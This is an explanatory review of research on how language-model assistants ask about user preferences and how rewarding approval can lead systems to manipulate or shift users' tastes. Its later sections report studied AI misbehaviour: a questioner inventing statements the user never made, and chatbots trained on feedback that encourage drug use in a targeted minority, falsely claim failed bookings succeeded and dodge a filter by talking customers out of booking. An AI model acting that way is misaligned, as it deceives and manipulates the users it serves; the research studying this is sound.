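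A real shop's assistant could do harm that the benchmark can't detect. Suppose a shop has many narrow boots with deep treads. Its assistant explains why tread depth matters, shows three pairs with deep treads and never mentions width. The customer learns something true and useful, and says she wants a deep tread. If she has wide feet, she still buys boots that hurt. The profile accurately records the preference she stated, and the assistant never said anything false.

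In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots that talked people into sponsored books similarly tended to describe the alternatives only briefly and flatly. An assistant that helps users form preferences would also have to decide what to describe and in how much detail. Saying less wouldn't solve the problem, because the customer with wide feet needs to hear about width as well as tread. A shop that sells only narrow boots has little reason to tell her about width.

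## How language models are trained to ask about preferences

Which product features a shop's assistant asks about, such as width or tread, depends largely on how its developers got it to ask questions. The simplest way is to prompt a language model to interview the user. Developers can also add a probability calculation that scores each possible question, or train the model on examples and rewards until it asks the kind of question they want.

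### Asking by prompt alone

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in which a language model reads the questions and answers so far and writes the next question. The transcript serves as the preference profile. To predict whether the user will like a new case, such as a news article, a language model reads the case together with the transcript. The method does not train the model for this task, reward it for good questions, or calculate which question would be most informative.

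Li and colleagues tried three formats for the model's questions. The model could invent an article and ask if the user would read it, ask a yes-or-no question such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?", or ask an open question about the user's hobbies. In early trials they also let people chat freely with the model, but the model sometimes repeated itself or followed the user's latest remark and strayed from the task.

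Human participants spent five minutes on the elicitation, then judged new cases in one of three areas: 16 newspaper and magazine articles, 28 situations in which someone wants to steal a loaf of bread, or an email-validation task. Li and colleagues measured how often the model's predictions agreed with these judgements. For articles and emails, open questions from the model led to better predictions than written instructions or labelled examples. For the stolen bread, they did as well as written instructions. People also said that answering took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

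That last finding makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because people judged the test cases after the questioning. Suppose the model asks whether hunger can excuse theft, and a woman who had never considered this decides that it can. She then judges a hungry thief more leniently than she would have before the questioning. A prediction based on the transcript matches her judgement, and it counts as accurate whether the questioning revealed a view she already held or helped to produce it.

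### How often asking makes the reply worse

Telling a model to ask questions does not guarantee a better reply. *PrefDisco* tested 21 models on ten sets of problems, ranging from competition maths to social situations, with simulated users. Each model wrote a generic reply, a reply after a chance to ask up to five questions, and a reply with the user's true profile in front of it. The benchmark scores the effect of asking as

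score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit of generic reply) / (fit with true profile − fit of generic reply)

A score of 100 means asking worked as well as knowing the profile, and a negative score means the model would have served its users better by asking nothing.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark as finding that 29% of elicitation attempts made the reply fit the user worse, and the benchmark's own abstract is worded similarly. But the 29% is the share of model-and-task combinations that had a negative score (61 of 210), not a share of conversations. Each task had 1,000 pairings of a persona with a problem, so a model could have a positive score on a task and still have made hundreds of replies worse, or a negative score and have improved hundreds. The share of conversations that went wrong could therefore be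 well above or below 29%.

The size of the harm also varied. Six of the 61 scores were between −1 and 0, while OpenAI's o3 scored −50.4 on a set of logic problems. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are no longer the newest.

One likely cause is that the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, though they could have asked five. Models that asked more tended to score higher, but when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more helped with social problems and hurt with maths and science. Trying to satisfy preferences also reduced accuracy. The models answered 65.2% of problems correctly in their generic replies, 61.8% when they had the true profile, and 60.1% when they had to ask, so about two-thirds of the drop occurred without any questioning.

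### Scoring questions with a probability model

Bose and colleagues use a small statistical model to choose the questions. Their method, CAPE, describes a user by her preferred level, from 1 to 5, on each of 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions. Most users in their data care about only two to four of these.

The developers start with complete profiles of earlier users. For each criterion, they fit a regression that predicts a user's level from whatever is known about the other 14. The regressions might find, for example, that people who dislike a conversational tone tend to want formal definitions. When a new user arrives, the program considers each criterion c that it hasn't asked about and calculates

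gain(c) = Σ [present variance of c′ − expected variance of c′ after an answer about c]

The sum runs over the other criteria c′, and the variance measures the uncertainty in the program's estimate of the user's level on each. The formula is a version of information gain that uses variance instead of bits. CAPE can ask about the criterion with the highest gain, or use a simpler rule and ask about the one with the highest variance. After five answers, it predicts the user's whole profile, including the criteria it never asked about, and GPT-4.1 writes a reply that fits that profile.

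In one published example, CAPE asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. It then asks the user who says yes about humour and the user who says no about formal definitions.

The table gives the main results on the scale from 0 (a generic reply) to 100 (a reply based on the true profile). The prompted and trained models are both versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, while CAPE has about 12,000 parameters.

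| Method | Medicine | Maths | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Treating every user as average, without asking anything, scored 75.5 across the four areas. CAPE's five questions raised the score to 80.8. Choosing the questions carefully added very little, since random questions came within 0.01 of the best selection rule on a five-point scale. Most of CAPE's success came from prior information about other people, much as most of the success with some of Toubia and colleagues' simulated customers came from a good prior.

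This works well for a user whose tastes follow the usual pattern. If a user dislikes both a chatty tone and formal definitions, CAPE may infer that she wants formal definitions unless it happens to ask about them. Bose and colleagues warn that correlations learned from a population can also carry social biases, and recommend letting users see and correct what a system has inferred.

#### Questions about values

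*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to people's values. It uses World Values Survey data from 5,652 British and American respondents, who each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, immigration and trust. The system summarises a person in 32 numbers and tracks its uncertainty about each number. To choose a question, it samples 64 versions of the person that are consistent with her answers so far. It then picks the question whose answer should reveal most about how she would answer a set of target questions.

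The system stops when the expected benefit of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the best question's expected benefit at the start. On the values survey, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and achieved 94% of the improvement in prediction that a full set of answers gave. Standard adaptive testing achieved at most 42%.

These savings depend on the target questions, just as the gain from asking about documentaries depended on whether the profile covered them. Xu and colleagues also split each multi-point scale at its midpoint, so a mild opinion and a strong one on the same side look the same in the profile.

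#### Questions in different formats

GUIDE, the system that Tiwari and colleagues built for investment advice, chooses among formats as well as topics. It can ask an investor to pick between two portfolios, to say which of two considerations matters more, or to confirm a rule such as a limit on risk. It represents her by 200 weighted guesses about what she values, each of which implies a ranking of the portfolios. Every format has its own formula for how likely each answer is under each guess. For a choice between portfolios a and b, which are worth u_a and u_b to her, the formula is

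P(she picks a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b) / 0.5))

If a is worth 0.35 more than b, GUIDE predicts that she will pick a about 67% of the time. It asks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about her ranking, after some adjustments.

One of these adjustments addresses a problem related to the winner's curse. Tiwari and colleagues point out that a program that always picks the highest-scoring option can end up favouring formats that are predicted to yield a lot of information but rarely do. GUIDE therefore takes into account how much its recent questions actually reduced its uncertainty.

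Separate formulas also give developers a place to correct for leading wording, if they know how people respond to it.

#### Questions worth their cost

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that builds on assistance games and chooses questions by their value of information. REVOIR keeps a list of guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user wants, and uses a language model to weight each guess by how well it fits the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates the answers that users with these different wants would give, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering, is better than that of acting at once.

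Whether an assistant should ask a question before acting can depend on whether the user can correct it afterwards. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right action is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0, and answering a question reduces that value by 0.1. If the assistant gets only one attempt, acting at once is worth 0.5 on average and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong attempt, and doing so reduces the value by 0.15, acting at once is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925 on average, so the assistant should act first.

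That saves the user some effort, but when she receives a finished draft, she may accept something she would not have asked for. In the health-valuation experiments, people's answers similarly moved towards the first offer they saw. REVOIR's calculation accounts for a draft's influence on the user only if its model of her includes that influence.

### Training a model to ask

Developers can instead train the language model itself to ask about preferences. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) does this by working backwards from finished profiles, each written by a language model from a MovieLens member's ratings. A larger model, Gemini 2.0, sorts a profile's contents from general to specific and writes questions about them. The program then deletes the answers one at a time, starting with the most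 specific, until the profile is empty.

Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the incomplete profile with the question that would recover the deleted information. Gemma, a seven-billion-parameter model, learned from these examples to ask first about subjects such as genre and decade and last about details such as special effects.

The training rewards Gemma for imitating example questions rather than for the results of asking them. Gemma learns to ask about whatever the profiles contain, so if they contain nothing about documentaries, perhaps because few members ever rated one, the training data has no examples of questions about them.

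Montazeralghaem and colleagues tested the model by having it ask up to ten questions. A second copy of Gemma answered from the full profile, and if the profile didn't contain an answer, the program recorded "No Preference". The researchers compared the rebuilt profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how much wording two texts share. Training the questioner raised the ROUGE score from 0.40 to 0.68 and the BLEU score from 0.28 to 0.49.

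Training the model that gave the answers also raised scores, even when the questioner stayed the same, because the trained model was better at finding answers in the profile. The scores therefore measure how well the two models perform together. A person may not find answers about her own tastes as easily.

#### Learning from a teacher that knows the preferences

In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) train an agent to make breakfast in a text-based simulation of a home. The simulated users have preferences, such as having non-dairy milk in their coffee or being served drinks before food, that the agent can discover only by asking. Training uses two language models, a "student" that doesn't know these preferences and a "teacher" that does.

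The student attempts a task, and at each step the teacher says what it would have done. Suppose the student serves the cereal plain and the teacher would have added almonds. The program asks the student to write a question that might have led it to the almonds, then scores the question:

usefulness = P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history)

Both probabilities come from the student. If the question scores above a threshold, it becomes the preferred response at that step, and serving the cereal plain becomes the rejected one. If the question isn't useful enough, the program uses the teacher's action instead, or skips the step if the student would have been very unlikely to take that action. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred responses more likely.

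The formula, as Patel and colleagues write it, includes the question but not the user's answer. If the program follows the formula literally, "Would you like almonds on that?" could score well just because the word "almonds" makes the student more likely to add them. A question that suggests the teacher's answer would then have an advantage over an open one such as "What would you like on top?"

The table shows results for simulated users who played no part in the training.

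| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained on its own best attempts (STaR-GATE) | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained with the teacher | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher | 65.5% | 0 |

STaR-GATE is an earlier method by Andukuri and colleagues. Patel and colleagues' version has the model attempt many tasks, then trains it to repeat the top third of its attempts, ranked by how many preferences they satisfied. This reinforces questions the model already asks, but an untrained model asks very few. The comparison with the teacher method puts STaR-GATE at a disadvantage, because Andukuri and colleagues designed it for conversations that end in a single reply, and because it had about 1,500 training examples here, while the teacher method had 5,000.

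Training with the teacher did not penalize questions, and the agent asked more than it needed to. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that, without any training, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences on the same benchmark, compared with 44% for the trained agent, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Calculating whether a question was worth asking worked better than training a model to ask, at least on this benchmark.

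#### Learning from a single score

The trained model in Bose and colleagues' comparison had less help. It asked each simulated user five questions and received one reward at the end of the conversation, based on how well its final reply fitted the user's true profile. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method, reinforces conversations that score better than others like them, but a single score doesn't show which of the five questions helped.

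The model ended up asking a nearly fixed list of questions. For one medical problem, eight users with different preferences all got the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention. According to the paper's table, only one of the eight cared about any of these. On maths problems, changing the user's answer never changed the next question. With CAPE, different answers led to different next questions in 39–62% of cases.

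In training, the model learned to keep asking questions that worked tolerably for many users, much as the popularity rule kept selecting questions about famous films. No developer chose to leave out the other subjects. In three of the four areas, the resulting replies fitted users less well than replies written for the average user.

### How the reward decides which question wins

Suppose half of a film service's users like musicals, and the assistant can ask either "Do you like musicals?" or "Everyone loves a good musical, don't they?" People answer the neutral question correctly 80% of the time. When asked the leading question, 95% of those who like musicals say yes, and so do 85% of those who don't.

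| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say yes | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a user likes musicals after a yes | 80% | 53% |
| Chance that a user likes musicals after a no | 20% | 25% |
| Information gained | 0.28 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Users classified correctly if the system believes every answer | 80% | 55% |

The system starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the user. The neutral question reduces this to 0.72 bits whichever way she answers. The leading question leaves almost 1 bit after a yes and 0.81 bits after a no, for an average of 0.98 bits.

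A reward for information therefore strongly favours the neutral question, while a reward for agreement favours the leading one, because 90% of users say yes to it, compared with 50% for the neutral question. A developer might unintentionally reward agreement, for instance by treating frequent confirmation of the assistant's guesses as a sign that it understands users.

A reward for both information and yes answers can favor either the neutral or the leading question. If the assistant gets one point for each bit of information and a bonus of w for each yes, the expected reward is 0.28 + 0.5w for the neutral question and 0.02 + 0.9w for the leading one. The leading question has the higher expected reward once w exceeds about 0.64.

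This calculation assumes that the system has an accurate model of how people answer each question. Suppose it instead repeats the mistake from the documentary example and treats a yes to the leading question as 80% reliable, the same as a yes to the neutral one. It then estimates an 80% chance that a user who says yes likes musicals, when the correct figure is about 53%.

The mistake also stops the reward for information from favoring the neutral question. The system now calculates that both questions yield 0.28 bits, so any bonus for agreement, however small, makes it choose the leading one. An assistant can therefore end up asking leading questions even if its developers reward it almost entirely for information.

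A reward for matching the user's true profile avoids this problem, because the leading question classifies only 55% of users correctly and the assistant loses reward for the rest. Bose and colleagues trained their model with this type of reward, and the teacher in Patel and colleagues' method has a similar role. Both methods require someone to know the true preferences. In a simulation, the researchers wrote them down in advance, but a company with real users has to use a substitute, such as what they do later.

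### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of these results come from conversations with simulated users, whose preferences the researchers fixed before the first question.

| Study | Who answers | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | People | Their own views |
| Xu and colleagues | Nobody, as the data are old survey answers | Real respondents' recorded choices |
| *PrefDisco* | Language model playing a persona | A fixed profile for each problem |
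| Bose and colleagues | Language model playing a persona | Profiles from the same benchmark |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Language model | A fixed intention |
| Patel and colleagues | Language model playing one of 16 personas | A handwritten list of preferences |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | Trained language model | A fixed profile based on film ratings |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Simulated investors | A preset investor profile |

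With a fixed profile, researchers can measure exactly how much of it an assistant recovers, which they can't do with people. But they can't detect a change in preferences, because the score always compares the result with the user's starting profile. If an assistant's questions would lead half of real shoppers to want deep treads, a simulated shopper who started indifferent would still count as indifferent at the end.

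Bose and colleagues explicitly instruct their simulated user not to make up preferences. If a question concerns something that isn't on its list, the simulated user should say that it has no strong preference. A real person, like the man buying his first stroller, may well come up with an answer on the spot and stick to it. Bose and colleagues say that their evaluation does not test noisy, inconsistent or evolving preferences, and that they don't address helping users form preferences they have not yet considered.

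Xu and colleagues' survey records have the same limitation as the replayed film ratings, because the respondents answered long before the system chose the order of the questions.

#### Simulated users and leading questions

A simulated user that reads its answers from a list may also respond to wording differently from a person. Suppose it answers both the neutral and the leading question about musicals as people answer the neutral one. An assistant in training then earns the same reward for either wording, even if the reward depends on the true profile, and may learn the leading one by chance. If it does, the share of users it classifies correctly falls from 80% to 55% when it talks to real people, and its developers could not have predicted the drop from the training results.

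Bose and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a questioner with a more cooperative simulated user, who added a sentence or two to each answer. The questioner began to attribute statements to the user that the user had never made. In the conversation they publish, the persona is a 39-year-old violin maker from Kraków, and the questioner begins all five questions by telling him that he has mentioned some preference or piece of knowledge, though he has mentioned none of them. He never objects, and mostly replies that he has no strong preference or that the assistant should decide.

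Bose and colleagues describe the invention as systematic and call it reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The published conversation supports only part of this. The simulated user, a violin maker, let false statements pass, so his replies gave the assistant no reason to stop making them. But the conversation doesn't show that the false statements earned a higher reward, since the assistant learned nothing useful from four of the five answers and never found out what he cared about. Bose and colleagues don't report how often simulated users let such statements pass. They also didn't put the same questions to people, some of whom would surely have objected that they had never said those things.

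The main experiments instead used a passive simulated user, who gives short answers and volunteers nothing. This made the comparison between methods cleaner, but a deployed assistant will also meet talkative and agreeable users.

For *PrefDisco*, three annotators judged which attributes were relevant in 20 scenarios, and their agreement was moderate. This helps establish whether the personas care about plausible things, but not whether simulated users respond to leading questions as people do. To test that, researchers could ask a group of people about their tastes, build a simulated user from each person's answers, and later put neutral and leading versions of new questions to both. If the leading version raised the share of yes answers by 40 percentage points among the people but only five among the simulated users, an assistant trained on the simulated users would have learned far too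 little about how leading questions distort people's answers.

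## What happens when the policy is rewarded for users' reactions

A company rarely knows its users' true preferences, so it usually rewards an assistant for reactions it can observe, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted recommendation or another hour of viewing. If users' tastes can change, the assistant can earn more of these reactions either by satisfying existing tastes or by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. In riggable learning, the user's preferences stayed fixed and the assistant could steer only its record of them. If the assistant changes the preferences themselves, its final record may be accurate because the user now wants something new.

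### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and one fixed reward function that scores what happens. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

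- S is the set of states of the world, such as which films a user has watched.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects her judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
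- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The transition rule T lets an action change the person as well as the world. The rewards R_θ represent how each version of the person would rate any step, including steps taken while she was in a different state. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The earlier Alice would rate the order badly and the later Alice would rate it well, but an ordinary MDP has a single reward function, which can represent only one of these ratings.

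Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if the person would not judge the same policy best in every cognitive state they could reach. Someone then has to decide which of the person's possible judgements count before any policy can be called the best.

A new cognitive state doesn't always bring a lasting change in preference. If Alice orders fast food because she skipped lunch, her old preference may return by evening. The paper leaves open whether hunger or a new belief should count as a change in reward, and notes that current methods for learning rewards mix these together.

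### Two evenings with a film assistant

In this invented example, a film service has excellent comedies and mediocre documentaries. A user who prefers documentaries would rate the films differently if she came to prefer comedies.

| Her taste | Rating of a documentary | Rating of a comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers documentaries | 6 | 4 |
| Prefers comedies | 3 | 9 |

On each of two evenings, the assistant asks about one genre and plays a film from it. The user starts out preferring documentaries. If the assistant opens with "Which of these would make you laugh most?" and plays a comedy, she prefers comedies by the second evening. If it asks about documentaries and plays one, she still prefers documentaries.

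| First film, second film | Judged by her taste at the time | Judged by her initial taste | Judged by her taste on the second evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, documentary | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Documentary, comedy | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Comedy, documentary | 4 + 3 = 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Comedy, comedy | 4 + 9 = 13 | 8 | 18 |

An assistant that maximises the ratings it receives will play two comedies, giving up 2 points on the first evening to gain 3 on the second. This is the worst of the four plans according to the user's original taste, but by far the best according to the taste she ends up with. If the service asked her afterwards, she would call it the best.

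When both tastes count, the answer depends on how the designer combines them. The comedy lover she could become would give two documentaries only 6, so the average across the two tastes is 9 for two documentaries and 13 for two comedies, which favours changing her taste. Suppose the designer instead requires that neither taste rate the plan below the two documentaries she would have watched without the assistant. The two comedies then fail, because her initial taste gives them 8 and the documentaries 12, and the assistant has to leave her taste unchanged.

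All of this arithmetic treats a point from a documentary lover as equal to a point from a comedy lover. If comedy fans rate more generously, a comedy fan's 9 may mean no more enjoyment than a documentary fan's 6. Philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can compare a person's satisfaction before and after their tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues try not to take a side.

### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

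Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. The third column of the table shows how each one applies to the two evenings.

| Objective | What it maximises | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step judged by the person's state at that step | Two comedies |
| Final reward | Every step judged by her state at the end | Two comedies |
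| Initial reward | Every step judged by her state at the start | Two documentaries |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step judged by the state she would have been in without the system | Two documentaries |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her states to evolve as they would have anyway | Two documentaries |
| Myopic reward | Only the present step, judged by her present state | Two documentaries |
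| Privileged reward | Every step judged by one state that the designer considers correct | Depends on the state chosen |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable state rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Two documentaries |

Real-time reward and final reward both have the fault shown in the example. They resemble common practice, though Carroll and colleagues say the match depends on simplifications. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. In RLHF, people judge a reply after reading it, which is close to final reward and gives the model an incentive to win them over by flattering them or hiding information.

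Initial reward can lead a system to change a user's preferences, even though it ignores any new tastes the system creates. In the paper's adaptation of a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can push him into that life, but he will hate it once he is there. A system rewarded according to his initial ambition pushes him into it and keeps pushing. The change in his preferences earns no reward, but it comes with being a poet. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, since he would have kept the ambition without the assistant, and so does privileged reward if the designer privileges the ambition. Initial reward can also lock someone into their initial preferences. A therapy chatbot that serves the outlook a patient had on the first day may reinforce unhealthy thinking that the patient would otherwise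 have come to question.

Myopic reward, which scores only the present step, fails with clickbait. A sensational headline gets a higher rating now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the service later, and the reward doesn't include that loss.

The remaining two objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, are too cautious. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but if she got one she would feel energised and be glad of it. Under both objectives, the trainer should do nothing, because the nudge would change her state and she objects to that while tired. The objectives would also stop a tutor or a therapist whenever a client's present self objected to the change.

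The counterexamples to these eight objectives don't rule out that another objective would work. Carroll and colleagues claim only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also point out that people help friends whose preferences are changing, in ways most of us find acceptable, without a formula for doing so.

### Steering tastes in a simulated recommender

Two years earlier, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) had tested whether a recommender would act on this incentive and whether a penalty would stop it. It used simulated users, because nobody can observe real preferences directly. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and all users started with similar tastes. Users whose tastes lay at two other places on the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement from them.

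The simulated tastes followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the present step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. They then trained a second version of each with a reward that gave equal weight to three judgements of the content:

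reward = value by current taste + value by initial taste + value by "natural" taste

The natural taste was the one a user would have developed while seeing random recommendations.

| Recommender | By taste at the time | By initial taste | By natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

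The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, with content that users would have valued at about zero under their original tastes. The one-step recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

The penalty kept tastes much closer to where they began. The 2022 paper says engagement fell only slightly, but for the long-horizon system it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The total of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the penalised recommender was trained on that total.

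A real service could not observe its users' tastes directly. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, to infer tastes from choices and predict how a new recommender would change those tastes. When they used this network both to train the recommenders and to score them, it correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on these estimates would have known which system was worse but badly underestimated the difference.

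Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting is like this. Their simulation shows what follows if tastes change as assumed, but it can't show that people's tastes change that way.

How "natural" taste is defined also matters. On a service where nine films in ten are comedies, random recommendations are mostly comedies too, so a documentary lover's natural taste might drift towards comedy even with no algorithm choosing the films, and the penalty would treat that drift as safe.

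### What a long planning horizon adds

In the two-evening example, an assistant optimised only for tonight plays a documentary, because it scores 6 points and a comedy scores 4. The comedy is worthwhile only if the second evening counts too. If changing her taste took ten evenings of comedies instead of one, the assistant would give up 20 points and then gain 3 an evening, so it would need seven more evenings to come out ahead. It would therefore change her taste if it were optimised over twenty evenings, but not over ten.

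Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that is certain and permanent once made. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will bring the change about. The gain recurs every day, so it eventually outweighs any one-off loss of reward.

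One-step optimisation removes that calculation, but users' tastes can still change. Suppose the documentary lover has had a long day and would rate a comedy 7 tonight and a documentary 6. A one-step assistant plays the comedy because it would get the higher rating. By tomorrow she prefers comedies, even though the assistant didn't accept a lower rating tonight in order to change her taste.

A short horizon can cause harm that a longer one would prevent. Clickbait attracts clicks now but drives users away later, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon lets a policy earn reward by influencing users slowly, but it also makes delayed losses count against that reward. Which effect matters more depends on the service.

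#### One-step systems that learn to invest

Developers may also believe that a system is short-sighted when it isn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test for this. At each step, an agent either cooperates with its past self or defects. Defecting adds half a point to the immediate reward and subtracts a full point from the reward at the next step. An agent that maximizes only immediate reward should therefore always defect, so an agent that cooperates must somehow be responding to the later reward.

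Ordinary one-step learners almost always defected, which passes the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores at the comparison and so were kept and copied. Q-learning, a different method, failed the test in three of five runs even without this selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time.

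The researchers also simulated a news service that was scored on how well it predicted clicks. In the simulation, showing a user an article raised her interest in its topic, and people used the service less when its top stories didn't interest them. With population-based training, predictions improved faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate ones caused less drift with population-based training than without it.

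One proposed remedy rotated the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple test but failed in the news simulation.

A company that trains several versions of a one-step question-picker and keeps the one with the best monthly figures would be doing something similar to population-based training. This is an inference from a toy model, but companies commonly select versions by their results, and the side effect could arise without anyone at the company intending it.

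In the news simulation, preference profiles can also become more accurate without any user changing. If documentary lovers find the service dull and leave, the remaining users are easier to predict, so average accuracy goes up.

### Language models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Conversations lasted one or two turns. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about urges they wanted to act on, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. In other settings, users asked about politics, sought advice on a risky decision, or tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed.

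Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Users probably wouldn't all reward a chatbot for endorsing a relapse, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users do so and had the rest prefer sound advice. Each user's background description included hints about which kind of user they were. The model learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and appropriate ones to the others. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training.

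Safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which the second model was worse at catching.

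These experiments show a model learning to win approval, but they mostly don't show preference change. The therapy and political conversations ended after a single reply, so the simulated users had no time to develop new tastes, and the model learned what each kind of user already rewarded. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful option went on to enjoy it and gave better ratings, a setup that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. The results are therefore almost entirely about short-sighted optimisation.

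Later work with people supports part of this picture. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In a live study, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the AI. So real people reward agreement, and agreement can change how they judge a particular quarrel, at least for a while.

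OpenAI also withdrew updates that had made its deployed models overly flattering, according to *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being. Neither source shows a deployed model picking out a vulnerable 2% of users, and Williams and colleagues' strongest finding comes from simulated users.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people rated their options right before and after talking to a neutral or a manipulative agent. They gave the two kinds of agent similar ratings, so user satisfaction would have been a poor way to detect the manipulation. The experiment didn't measure preferences later, so it can't show whether any shift lasted. The manipulative agents were designed to manipulate, so the experiment also doesn't test whether rewarding an agent for approval would make it manipulative.

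### From recommendations and replies to questions

The 2022 simulation and the news service experiment were about recommendations, while Williams and colleagues studied replies. None of these experiments trained a system whose only job was to choose questions.

The argument about incentives also applies to asking questions, because an action in a DR-MDP can be anything that might change the world or the person. If a question would move users towards tastes that earn more reward, a sufficiently capable optimiser with a long enough horizon has an incentive to ask it.

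There is some direct evidence that training on approval can produce questions of this kind. In the booking experiment, the model sometimes hid the failed booking by asking the customer for more information. It also learned to ask things like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" These questions earned better ratings than admitting the error. But they served to avoid disapproval, and nobody checked whether they would make a customer less interested in going to New York. The customers were simulated, so they couldn't lose interest in any meaningful sense.

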